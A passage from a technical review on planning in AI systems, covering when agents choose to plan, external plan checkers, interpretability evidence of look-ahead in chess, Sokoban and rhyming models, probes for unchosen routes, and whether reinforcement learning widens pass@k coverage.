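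Before this training, the forward-comparison model wrote a second plan for about 80% of puzzles, often after predicting that its first plan would work. Afterwards it wrote one for about 31%, and only after predicting that the first plan would fail. That prediction was correct at least 95% of the time. The model's success rate rose from 30% to 41%, while the average number of imagined moves fell from 28 to 22.

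The branching model improved from 30% to 50%. It tried slightly more alternatives per puzzle, 1.89 instead of 1.70, and concentrated them on moments when a wrong push could make the puzzle unsolvable.

These results are good evidence that Agima itself decides when to consider alternatives. No outside program told it when to start a second plan. Its earlier examples either contained a single plan or were set up from the start to compare two, so they did not teach it to wait for the first plan's predicted result before deciding whether to write a second. But the forward-comparison model now rarely compares two workable plans. It usually accepts the first plan it predicts will succeed, which is satisficing as described earlier. It also fails to recognize many bad plans. It failed on 59% of puzzles but wrote a second plan for only 31%, so on at least 28% it accepted a single plan that failed.

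### Deciding whether to plan at all

A system can also save effort by not planning when a quick response is good enough. In *When to Plan*, Labiosa and Hanna (2026) trained a small network to decide when to plan for agents that are not language models. At each decision point, the network either calls a fast learned policy for one action or runs an A* planner with an exact world model to get a short, medium or long plan.

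Each action takes one unit of time, and planning k steps ahead takes 0.5k units. Making and carrying out a ten-step plan therefore takes 15 units, so planning is worthwhile only if the fast policy would need more than 15 steps to get as far.

The fast policy consists of four neural networks trained on the planner's solutions to half the tasks. The choosing network receives the distance to the goal, the previous choice, a measure of the four networks' uncertainty, and a short history of all three. For continuous movements, the uncertainty is how much the four networks' proposed actions vary. For a list of moves, it is −Σ P(j) log P(j), where P(j) is the average probability that the four networks give to move j. This value is highest when the average probability is spread evenly over many moves.

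| Task | Average time with learned choice | Always react | Best fixed planning length | Share of choices to react |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing boxes | 24.3 | 133.0 | 44.7 | 44% |
| Fetching a key and opening a door | 25.1 | 135.2 | 27.2 | 24% |
| Moving a robot arm | 12.2 | 132.4 | 30.0 | 77% |
| Maze | 19.3 | 56.2 | 24.5 | 51% |
| Navigation with continuous movement | 39.6 | 140.8 | 41.2 | 20% |

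The learned choice was fastest in all five tasks, though only slightly in two. In box pushing, removing the uncertainty measure raised the time to 73.9, and removing the history raised it to 110.7. When Labiosa and Hanna made planning more demanding, the network selected the fast policy more often. In three of the tasks, they also let the fast policy keep learning from the planner's solutions, and as it improved, the network stopped calling the planner. A planner with a learned, imperfect world model would be less reliable, so these results probably overstate the value of planning with such a model.

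In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025) taught a language model to make a similar decision itself. At each step, the model can write a new plan before acting or continue with the old one. As with any further computation, a new plan is worthwhile if the expected improvement outweighs the drawbacks, which here include the tokens written, any delay and the confusion that results from changing plans too often. Reinforcement learning trains the model to approximate this comparison rather than calculate it, by rewarding success and penalizing the tokens in each plan.

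A Llama model with 70 billion parameters and no special training did best when prompted to plan at moderate intervals, both in Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, and in a search through a partly hidden network of locations. In the network search, planning before every action caused the most backtracking. Models told to plan only when necessary tended to plan every time or never.

Paglieri and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 1,024 Crafter games that included written plans. A version trained on the same actions without the plans made less progress. After reinforcement learning, the planning model slightly outscored a model with 70 billion parameters and wrote 85% fewer tokens. When the researchers used only reinforcement learning, the model that was allowed to plan did worse than the one that wasn't.

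The trained model also followed plans written by people. With these plans it collected diamonds, the final goal in Crafter, which it never did on its own. This is direct evidence that a written plan can steer a model's actions. The model works from one plan at a time, so the result is not evidence about rejected plans. A higher penalty on tokens made the model write fewer plans with little loss in performance, so it may also have learned to do some planning without writing it down.

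### Proposals from a model, checks from a program

A language model can also leave the checking to another program. Kambhampati and colleagues call this design LLM-Modulo:

1. The model writes a candidate plan.
2. One or more external checkers test it.
3. If it fails, a controller sends the criticisms back to the model.
4. The model writes another plan, and the process repeats until a plan passes or the program reaches its limit.

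A checker's feedback on a plan may be a simple rejection, one error or a full list of errors. Reliable programs have to check requirements such as whether the plan's actions are legal and whether it reaches the goal. A language model can help judge style, such as whether the plan is easy for people to follow.

*LexiCon* (2025) describes a typical checker for written plans, which simulates a plan step by step, as described earlier. It also labels a valid plan "suboptimal" if it is longer than the best known one. If the model's wording doesn't match a legal action, the checker replaces it with the legal action whose spelling is closest. This avoids rejecting plans over small differences in format, but it may also correct the model's real mistakes.

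Every plan that passes a correct checker is valid according to the checker's rules, even if the model is unreliable. But the system finds a valid plan only if the model proposes one. With up to 15 rounds of feedback, GPT-era models solved 82% of problems in the blocks world, but only about 10% when researchers disguised the names of the objects and actions. The checker works equally well with either set of names, so the difference must come from the model's proposals.

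Kambhampati and colleagues go further, arguing that language models can neither plan nor check plans by themselves. In one of their experiments, GPT-4 had to colour a network so that linked points had different colours. Asking it to criticise its own answers made the results worse, because it sometimes rejected correct colourings. Their warning was fair for models of the time, but Agima's accurate rejections show that training can produce a useful checker inside a model, at least for one narrow task. *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners* (2026) still describes the planning abilities of language models as "contested".

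Kambhampati and colleagues accept that a conventional planner can be vastly more efficient than a language model when it can handle the problem. Their design is for problems that nobody has fully translated into formal rules. In travel planning, for instance, separate checkers can test the budget and the variety of attractions. Ten rounds of feedback made models about six times as successful on a travel benchmark, though from a very low starting point.

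Later systems divide the work differently. In one set-up in *SokoBench* (2026), the model only translates a Sokoban puzzle into PDDL, and a conventional planner solves it using human-written rules. The planner does all the searching, so a solved puzzle is evidence that the model can translate, but not that it can plan. *A Systematic Study of Large Language Models for Task and Motion Planning* (2025) gives the model more to do. An established robot-planning system still directs the search, but the language model replaces one of its components, such as the one that proposes sequences of actions. The system checks each proposal and prompts the model again if one fails.

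If no formal rules are available, researchers can train the checker as well. *GNNVerifier* (2026) represents a plan as a graph of linked steps and trains a neural network on correct plans and deliberately damaged copies of them. The trained network's feedback helps a language model correct its plans. Unlike a correct rule-based checker, the network may approve a plan that doesn't work.

Checkers can also be useful in training. *Teaching LLMs to Plan* (2025) uses VAL, a standard program for checking PDDL plans, to give a model feedback on its reasoning. If this improves the model's first proposals, it should need fewer rounds of checking later. The paper leaves reliable self-checking by models to future research.

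In *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs* (2026), a language model writes a program meant to solve every problem of a given type, and a proof that it does. A proof checker then verifies the proof. This takes more work than checking one plan, but it covers problems nobody has posed yet, and the finished program can solve them without the language model.

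## Evidence of unchosen futures inside neural networks

Checking that a plan works doesn't show which alternatives the system represented before producing it. A neural network could correctly send the delivery robot to the bridge with or without considering the ferry. Written reasoning isn't sufficient evidence either, because an alternative it mentions may have no effect on the choice. Researchers therefore examine the network's activations, the numbers it computes between its input and its output.

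Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, distinguishes three claims that such research might support. Applied to the ferry route, they are:

- Content: the activations contain information about the ferry route, such as that it takes 40 minutes.
- Computation: the network worked this out while it was deciding, instead of relying on a prediction stored during training.
- Guidance: the information affected the choice. If the network had represented the ferry route as taking 20 minutes, for example, it would have sent the robot to the ferry.

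Each claim needs its own evidence. A network could simulate the ferry trip and then choose the bridge out of habit, in which case the computation would not guide the choice. It could also choose by comparing two stored travel times, without simulating either trip. Comparing stored values is enough for selective deliberation, but constructive deliberation requires all three claims to be true of at least two options.

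### Probes and interventions

A probe is a simple classifier that learns to predict some fact from a network's activations. If g is a list of activations, a linear probe computes a score wₖ · g for each possible answer k and picks the answer with the highest score. Researchers run the network on many problems, fit the weights wₖ using some of the problems, and test the probe on the rest.

A successful probe shows that the information is present in a readable form, which supports the content claim, but the network may not use that information. The probe may also have computed part of the answer itself, since a powerful classifier could learn to find the ferry route from the raw map. Researchers therefore keep probes simple and compare them with the same kind of probe trained on the raw input or on a network with random weights. A failed probe is harder to interpret, because the information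 may be present in a form the probe can't read.

In an intervention, researchers change a network's activations while it is running and observe whether its output changes. They can set some activations to zero (ablation), replace them with activations from a different input (patching) or push them in a chosen direction (steering). If changing the activations that represent the ferry's travel time changes the choice, this supports the guidance claim. But a large enough change almost anywhere can disrupt a network, so researchers also need to make similar changes elsewhere and compare the effects.

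The computation claim is the hardest to test. Everything in the activations comes from the input and the network's training, so finding a future represented there doesn't show whether the network built it step by step or retrieved it. To tell which, researchers have to trace how information moves through the network.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied Leela Chess Zero, a strong program that combines a neural network with tree search, as AlphaZero does. They used only the network, which takes one position and returns a probability for each move in a single pass, so any look-ahead had to happen inside it.

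The researchers selected about 22,500 puzzles with a single winning first move, which Leela found and a weaker version of the network missed. In one of them, the player moves a knight to g6, the opponent captures it with a pawn, and the player checkmates by moving a rook to h4. The rook move is the third, counting both players' moves.

Leela keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so Jenner and colleagues could patch one square at a time, replacing its activations with those from a slightly altered position in which Leela preferred a different move but the weaker network's output hardly changed. In the tenth of Leela's 15 layers, patching the square where the third move would land lowered the log odds of the correct first move, log(p / (1 − p)), by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most sensitive of the 61 squares with no special role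 in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

A probe given the first move predicted where the third would land with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a network with random weights.

Jenner and colleagues also traced how Leela used this information. Attention heads, which carry information between squares, were important in two ways:

- One head often carried information from the landing square of the third move to that of the first. Removing this single link, out of about 1.5 million, lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles.
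- Other heads connected squares between which a particular type of piece can move. The researchers blocked the heads for the third move's piece from carrying information out of its landing square. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles.

The second result suggests that Leela computes what a piece could do from a square it has not yet reached. Together, the experiments support all three claims for the line of play Leela chose, at least in difficult tactical positions. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether Leela compares that line with others.

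In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) studied 609 puzzles in which two lines, A and B, were about equally good and Leela gave each a probability of about one half. Patching the landing square of B's first move made Leela more likely to choose A, which is unsurprising because the patch directly disrupts B. But patching the landing square of B's third move often had the same effect. B's continuation had evidently been making Leela more likely to choose B, even when Leela would have chosen A without the patch.

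This is fairly good evidence that a network can weigh two futures in a single pass. But the two lines were almost equally attractive, so the experiment doesn't show that Leela also looks ahead from moves it rates as clearly worse. Cruz accepts that the results can't rule out sophisticated pattern matching. The same study found traces of moves up to the seventh in a line, though the probe was much less accurate for distant moves.

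Look-ahead may also fail to determine the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats Jenner and colleagues' analyses on puzzles whose solutions Leela "forgets", to test whether look-ahead fails on them or works normally but is overridden. According to the paper's subtitle, "learned priors" override look-ahead. If so, Leela can work out a winning continuation and still play something else.

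### Plans inside Sokoban agents

Leela learned from the results of another program's tree search, so we might expect it to imitate search. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that learned the box-pushing game Sokoban by reinforcement learning, without an explicit world model or a planner to copy. Its network has three layers, each with 32 activations per square of an 8-by-8 grid, and updates these activations three times before each move.

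Bush and colleagues trained one probe to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and another to predict the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Both probes could also predict "never". Each probe had only 160 weights, one for each pairing of 32 activations with five possible outputs, but it did far better than a similar probe that received the raw board.

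Combined, the probes' predictions for all the squares form a map of the agent's plan. Over successive updates, the decoded routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, often in several places at once. When the researchers kept the agent still for the first five steps, giving it 15 extra updates, the decoded plans became better predictions of its later moves.

They then tried to change the plan. They built 200 levels where the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and another 200 where it could push a box to a target by a short or a long route. Normally the agent took the short one. To steer it, they added the probe's weights for "never" to the activations on the short route, and the weights for the appropriate direction to a square at the start of the long route. As a control, they used random weights of about the same size. The table shows how often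 the agent completed the level by the long route:

| Layer changed | Walking, probe weights | Walking, random weights | Pushing, probe weights | Pushing, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The plan therefore affects what the agent does. But the researchers supplied the long route themselves, so the experiment doesn't show that the agent had considered it.

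The evidence of rejected routes is weaker. In some examples, the decoded plan first pushed a box along a shorter but impossible route, then switched to a longer one that worked. Bush and colleagues present these as illustrations and don't count how often this happens. Their method is also poorly suited to finding competing plans. The probes were trained on what the agent eventually did and give only one prediction per square, so they can reveal an abandoned plan only if it was briefly the leading one.

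In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) report similar plans in a recurrent network, which carries its activations over from step to step. The plan predicts actions about 50 steps ahead and affects what the network does. The network sometimes moved in circles at the start of a level, which gave it more time to compute before committing to a push, and training rewarded this behaviour.

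*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains part of the mechanism. Certain groups of activations, called path channels, each represent pushing a box in one direction. The connections between these groups encode how each push changes a box's position, and extend the plan forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. Obstacles produce negative values in the channels.

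This is unusually direct evidence for the computation claim, because the researchers identified connections that build the plan. It also shows that an agent without an explicit world model can learn part of one, which in the delivery problem's notation is part of γ(s, a). The negative values mark squares where a route can't continue, but they don't show that the network builds a complete second plan and compares it with the first.

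### Planned rhymes in language models

A rhyming couplet is easier to write if the writer chooses the last word early. Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model, appears to do so. Anthropic researchers examined the model's features, which are patterns of activation that they associate with particular concepts. At the line break between the two lines of a couplet, features for possible rhyming words were already active, including "rabbit" and "habit" in one poem.

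Claude would normally have ended this poem with "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Claude ended the line with "habit" and changed the words leading up to it. They also activated features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 other poems, without choosing either word to fit the rhyme. Claude ended the line with the selected word in 70% of cases. The same kind of intervention at other points in the text had no effect on the ending.

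Here the researchers did find an unchosen alternative, since the features for "habit" were active before Claude wrote the line that ended in "rabbit". They also found that the selected word influenced the rest of the line. But the alternative was a single word, and the experiments don't show that Claude worked out a line for each candidate and compared the lines.

Later studies suggest that such planning varies considerably between models. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui tested Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models at more than ten sizes. In all three families, a linear probe at the end of the first line could detect information about the coming rhyme, and the signal was stronger in larger models. But activation patching showed that only Gemma-3-27B relied on that information. Probing alone would have missed this difference and suggested that all three families plan rhymes.

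*What's the plan?* reports that steering can change the rhyme, or the answer to a question, in many models. This may be compatible with Ma and Rui's result, because the interventions test slightly different things. Steering can add a stronger signal than a model normally produces, so it may show that a model can follow a planned word even if it doesn't usually rely on one.

*(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* sets a stricter test for planning, requiring that the representation of the planned word also affect the words that prepare for it. For example, a model that is going to write "accountant" must first write "an" instead of "a". Some models had features for the planned word that caused them to write "an", and removing these features changed the output. In rhyming couplets, models often identified a rhyme in advance, but even large ones seldom planned far ahead. Steering models towards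 a planned word produced some planning, more so in larger models.

### Unused routes on a written map

It is hard to list all the alternatives in a rhyming task, because many words may fit. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) therefore trained small language models to find routes on maps. Each prompt listed a map's links in random order, and the model had to write a route from a fixed start to a fixed goal. In the part of the study about alternatives, every map had two correct routes and one incorrect decoy, and the three shared no intermediate points.

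The researchers trained another network to compress the model's activations before its answer into one of a limited number of codes. They did the same for whole routes, then measured how much one code reveals about the other by their mutual information:

I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

The sum is over all pairs of codes. If A and B are independent, then p(a, b) = p(a) p(b) for every pair, and the mutual information is zero.

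On maps the models solved, their activations shared more information with the correct route they didn't write than with the decoy. On short routes, the ratio between the two was 7.60 for a model trained to predict one token at a time and 6.29 for one trained to predict several. On longer routes, the ratios fell to 1.45 and 1.82.

This supports the content claim for unchosen futures, but the researchers didn't intervene on the activations, so the results can't show that the unused route affected the choice. The two routes were also equally good, so there was no reason to reject the unused one. A model that worked backwards from the goal might mark both correct routes as connected to the goal without comparing them. There is some sign that the model worked backwards, because on short routes the activations shared more information with the second intermediate point than with the first.

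### Reconstruction by elimination

Sion tried to detect routes that a larger model had passed over. The study, a single-author preprint, uses Gemma-4-31B-it, a language model from Google. Each prompt describes a small map with two opening actions, A and B, that lead to separate branches with rewards at the end. The model has to answer with the letter of the better action. Three other models were too inaccurate at this task to be useful.

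In the first version of the experiment, a probe had to identify the final state on the unchosen branch. Sion dropped this version before examining any activations, because in all 300 pilot maps that state had the lowest reward printed in the prompt, so a simple program could have found it without following a route.

In the replacement, the probe had to pick the second state on the unchosen branch from six candidates, using activations recorded just before the answer. The maps came in pairs that differed in the unchosen branch but had the same best action, and the probe had to be right on both maps in a pair. Independent random guesses would get both right about 2.8% of the time.

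Sion fixed the probe and the success criteria in advance, then ran the final test once, on 293 pairs. The probe scored 0.020, while a baseline using only seven features of the text and the model's choice of A or B scored 0.195. To meet the criteria, the probe had to beat four baselines, and it beat only one.

Further analysis showed that the probe was unreliable even for states that the prompt explicitly connected with the chosen action. It represented each candidate label by the model's starting values for the label's tokens, which are the same in every prompt. Sion then used a new probe that represented each label by the model's activations at the point where it reads the label in the prompt. On the development data, this probe found the unchosen state in both maps for 68.8% of pairs.

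The probe could have succeeded by elimination, because there were only two states at the relevant depth, one on each branch. If it could identify the chosen state, it could infer the other. Similarly, someone who knows that the delivery robot must start with either the bridge or the ferry, and learns that it will start with the bridge, can name the ferry without any evidence that the robot considered it. A control that identified the chosen state and picked the other one scored 81.8%, well above the new probe.

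Sion therefore redesigned the maps. The unchosen branch now had two continuations, one leading to a reward and the other to a dead end. The two continuations swapped roles between the maps in a pair, while the chosen route stayed the same. In one version, the rules that changed came after both labels in the prompt, so the labels' activations were identical in the two maps. Any method that relied only on those activations and the model's choice would give the same answer for both maps and be right exactly half the time.

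The chance level also needed correcting. Two independent guesses between two options are both right a quarter of the time, but a probe that always gave opposite answers for the two maps would get both right half the time, even with no information about the routes. Sion switched to accuracy on single maps, for which chance is 0.50, and used a statistical test that allows for dependence between the two answers.

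| What the probe had to identify | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| First state on the chosen branch, from 12 candidates | 0.886 |
| Continuation of the chosen route | 0.756 |
| Rewarded continuation of the unchosen route, changed rules after the labels | 0.521 |
| Rewarded continuation of the unchosen route, changed rules before the labels | 0.703 |

The first two results were controls to check that the probe could read information about routes. An earlier version of the probe had scored only 0.399 on the first control, so Sion treated its failure to find the unchosen continuation as inconclusive. The improved probe passed both controls, but its accuracy of 0.521 on the unchosen route was still indistinguishable from chance (p = 0.18).

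The 0.703 in the last row suggests that the activations can contain some information about the unchosen route. In that version, the model had already read the changed rules when it reached the labels, so the labels' activations could differ between the maps. A probe that used only the labels' activations scored 0.445, so the information seems to be readable only when they are combined with the activations just before the answer. The model could still have obtained this information by working backwards from the reward, without simulating the route. Sion also made this comparison after the planned analyses.

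Sion doesn't conclude from the 0.521 result that the model lacks a representation of the unchosen route. The experiment used one model, one kind of probe and activations from selected points in the prompt, and the information might exist elsewhere or in another form. The probe might also have missed a weak signal. If the probe's true advantage over chance were only 0.02, even a new test with about 600 groups of maps would have had roughly a 35% chance of detecting it. Sion decided not to run that test because another negative result would have provided little evidence about whether the representation existed.

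## Testing whether a planner can build options or only choose among them

A tester can learn how a planner works without looking inside it, by controlling which options it has and what does the choosing. A planner can fail because none of its candidates is adequate, or because it has an adequate one and picks another. Coverage is the probability that at least one adequate option is among the candidates. Selection accuracy is the probability that the planner chooses an adequate option, given that one is there. If it then carries out its choice correctly,

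probability of success = coverage × selection accuracy

Two very different systems can therefore get the same score:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Selection accuracy | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Success working alone | 45% | 45% |
| Success with a supplied list that contains a good option | 50% | 90% |
| Success with free generation and a perfect checker | 90% | 50% |

The fourth row assumes that selection accuracy carries over to the supplied list, but it may not. B's figure of 0.9 comes only from problems for which B had found a good option, which were probably easier. If B chose correctly only half the time on the other problems, its success rate with the supplied list would be 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 70%.

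In the Game of 24 results of Yao and colleagues, described earlier, the system was much better at building options than at choosing among them. With 100 chains of reasoning, coverage was 0.49, but the vote solved only 9% of games, so selection accuracy was about 0.18. Perfect coverage with the same selection accuracy would raise the share of games solved to 18%, whereas a perfect checker with the same coverage would raise it to 49%.

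### Changing one thing at a time

The most direct test of coverage is to supply the missing option. If a tester adds the riverside plan to the two plans in the delivery robot's memory, the robot scores it at 27.5 minutes and chooses it. Its earlier average of 32 minutes was therefore due to the missing plan rather than poor scoring. With a language model, one person should write all the options, because the model might otherwise recognise the good one by its style.

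Replacing the evaluator tests the other factor. If a perfect checker picks from the system's own candidates and success rises sharply, the system had been generating good options and passing them over. A second useful comparison is a random picker, which succeeds 20% of the time when one option in five is good. An evaluator that does no better contributes nothing.

Neither test can distinguish a planner that builds its options from one that chooses from an enormous library, because both planners may have high coverage. To tell them apart, the tester has to change the problem in ways the library's author would not have foreseen.

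One way to test this is to rename the actions and objects in a planning problem. If "pick up" becomes "feast" and "block" becomes "object", every valid plan stays valid after translation. A planner that works from the rules should do as well as before, while a system that recalls plans from familiar words should do worse. But strange names could also make the rules harder to read. A tester can check this by asking the system to predict the results of single actions under the new names. If it gets those right and still can't plan, difficulty reading the rules is unlikely to be the problem.

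A tester can also change the rules so that a familiar solution stops working. If the tester closes the riverside path, a constructive robot goes back to planning a return through the depot, whereas a robot that had memorised the 27.5-minute plan still heads for the path. Fang and colleagues cite evidence that language models can do worse when a task's premises or rules change, even if they appeared to succeed on the original.

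The tester can also require longer plans made from the same actions. A planner that only chooses from a library of stored plans fails abruptly once the required plan is longer than any in the library. A constructive planner's score usually falls too, because a longer plan gives it more chances to make a mistake. If it gets each step right 98% of the time, independently of the others, it completes 82% of ten-step plans, 36% of fifty-step plans and 13% of hundred-step plans. The tester therefore has to compare the drop in score with the drop that the single-step error rate predicts, because a falling score alone does not show that the system was only choosing from stored plans.

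### How language models do on formal planning problems

Researchers have applied the renaming test most often to problems written in PDDL, the action-rule notation described earlier. PlanBench, which Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues introduced in 2022, includes ordinary blocks-world problems and a "mystery" version with disguised names. GPT-4 solved roughly a third of the ordinary problems and almost none of the disguised ones.

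The results changed with OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) reported that it solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones. It solved only about 24% of larger blocks-world problems that needed 20 to 40 steps. The model could solve nearly all the familiar problems, but its accuracy still fell when the names changed or the plans got longer.

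*The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) compared GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 with LAMA, a conventional planner, on harder problems from a recent planning competition. The models had to write complete plans. GPT-5 solved about as many problems as LAMA. All three models did worse when the researchers disguised the names in the problems, though the drop was smaller than for earlier models. Disguising the names shouldn't make LAMA do worse, because it doesn't use their meaning.

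*SokoBench*, the 2026 study of simplified Sokoban puzzles mentioned earlier, found that the reasoning models it tested still became steadily less reliable once a solution needed more than about 25 moves.

These studies give good reason to think that language models can do more than retrieve familiar plans. A model that solves half of a set of disguised problems is getting much of its answer from the rules. But scores still drop when problems are disguised, which shows that familiar words help. The scores combine coverage and selection accuracy, because each model submits one plan after whatever search it has done in its own text. Developers have since released stronger models, so the scores probably understate what current systems can do.

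### What pass@k measures

To measure a language model's coverage, researchers can draw many answers and count a problem as solved if any of them is correct. The score is called pass@k, where k is the number of answers. If each answer is correct with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

and the score for a benchmark is the average over its problems. In practice p is unknown. If a model writes n answers and c of them are correct, the usual estimate is

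1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. The fraction is the probability that k answers drawn from the n are all wrong. With two correct answers out of ten, the estimate of pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 78%.

A model's rank can depend heavily on k. On a benchmark of two problems, a model that always solves the first and never the second scores 50% at any k. A model that solves each problem 10% of the time scores 10% with one attempt but almost 100% with a hundred.

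A high score at large k can also include lucky guesses. Answers in the American mathematics contest AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed uniformly would get a pass@256 of 23% and a pass@1024 of 64%. Language models don't guess uniformly. Researchers can read a model's written steps to check whether a correct answer came from valid reasoning.

Failing at a given k also doesn't show that a model can't solve a problem. If p is 0.001, a model has a 77% chance of failing all 256 attempts. In principle, a language model gives some tiny probability to every possible text, including every correct solution, so coverage is meaningful only for a stated number of attempts.

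### Does reinforcement learning widen what a model can produce?

Developers train reasoning models by having them write several answers to a problem, checking the answers automatically and making the correct ones more likely. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. It clearly improves scores when the model gets one attempt per problem. Researchers disagree about whether the trained model can solve problems that the original model could not, or is only more likely to produce solutions that the original could already write.

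*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original ("base") models caught up and overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about nine percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. In a separate training run, the success rate on the training problems with one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts steadily fell.

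Yue and colleagues also checked whether the base models were guessing. They read the models' reasoning on the hardest problems the models had solved in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. The base model had reasoned validly at least once on 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model on 23. On AIME, the base model could solve nearly all the problems that the trained model could.

Training on solutions written by a stronger model, by contrast, raised the whole pass@k curve above the base model's. Yue and colleagues concluded that this kind of training can introduce new ways of reasoning, while current reinforcement learning stays within what the base model can already do.

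Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) disagreed in *ProRL*, arguing that earlier experiments had trained models too briefly and on too few kinds of problem. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for over 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. On some tasks, the trained model succeeded where the starting model had failed in every attempt. Coverage grew most where the starting model was weak, and grew little or shrank on some mathematics problems where it was already strong.

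#### Gains hidden by losses

A later reply, *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), explains how training could add new abilities while pass@k falls. Training typically draws only about eight answers per problem. If one of the eight is correct, the model's chance of solving the problem in a single attempt is probably around 1/8, which already makes pass@256 indistinguishable from 1. Further training on that problem can't improve its pass@256, but it concentrates the model on a few favoured lines of reasoning, which can make other problems unsolvable.

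Chen and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on about 7,500 mathematics problems, going through the set 20 times. Over the last 15 rounds, average pass@1 on two benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training, mostly early on, but the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of others.

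Some of those gains could be luck. If a model has a 0.001 chance of solving a problem on each attempt and fails 256 times, it still has a 23% chance of solving it in the next 256 attempts without any training. A second experiment is better evidence. Chen and colleagues trained only on problems for which all eight answers had been wrong, and pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Training only on problems that the model already solved tended to lower pass@256.

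They then designed a training method that concentrates on problems with few or no correct answers:

| Benchmark | Pass@1, base | Pass@1, new method | Pass@256, base | Pass@256, ordinary training | Pass@256, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 64.5% | 75.6% | 96.2% | 92.0% | 96.6% |
| OlympiadBench | 28.5% | 37.1% | 78.5% | 68.7% | 78.5% |
| MinervaMath | 24.4% | 37.1% | 80.9% | 72.4% | 81.1% |
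| AIME 2025 | 7.4% | 9.9% | 53.3% | 50.0% | 63.3% |

This is good evidence that one-attempt scores can improve without reducing coverage, but the evidence that the new method increases coverage is much weaker. Pass@256 barely changed on three benchmarks, and the ten-point gain on AIME 2025 amounts to three problems out of 30. Scoring answers less strictly raised the base model's results, so part of the improvement in pass@1 may come from presenting answers in the expected format.

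#### Problems that provide no signal

Many training methods learn nothing from a problem that defeats every attempt. They give each answer i an "advantage",

Âᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / (σ + ε)

where rᵢ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, r̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If one answer in eight is correct, its advantage is about 2.6 and that of each wrong answer about −0.4, so training strongly favours the correct one. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero. Chen and colleagues avoided this by scoring wrong answers as −1 without subtracting the group's mean, which at least makes the failed answers less likely.

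Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, combined reinforcement learning with worked solutions from a teacher. In each of three rounds, they measured which problems the model could solve in 256 attempts, trained it on the teacher's solutions to 20 problems near or just beyond the limit of what it could solve, and then applied ordinary reinforcement learning. Across five models, average pass@256, the share of problems solved within 256 attempts, ended 9.8 points above that of the base models. Reinforcement learning without the teacher lowered it by half a point.

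This result is compatible with Yue and colleagues' view because the worked solutions came from outside the model. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) makes the same distinction between imitation and search, which can give a model new solutions to learn from, and ordinary reinforcement learning, which redistributes probability among the solutions the model already samples. Cai and colleagues add that very few worked solutions may be enough.

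The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on how the model was trained beforehand. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, a 2026 paper, applied reinforcement learning directly to a partly trained model, and both pass@1 and pass@32 rose. When the model was first trained on correct solutions to the same questions, that training raised pass@32, and the reinforcement learning that followed slightly lowered it. *Ring-Zero* (2026) reports that in a much larger model, with a trillion parameters, pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept rising. The paper interprets this as a phase of discovery followed by one of sharpening, but still describes what the model learned before reinforcement learning as a "rigid upper bound".

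#### Why sharper steps can widen coverage

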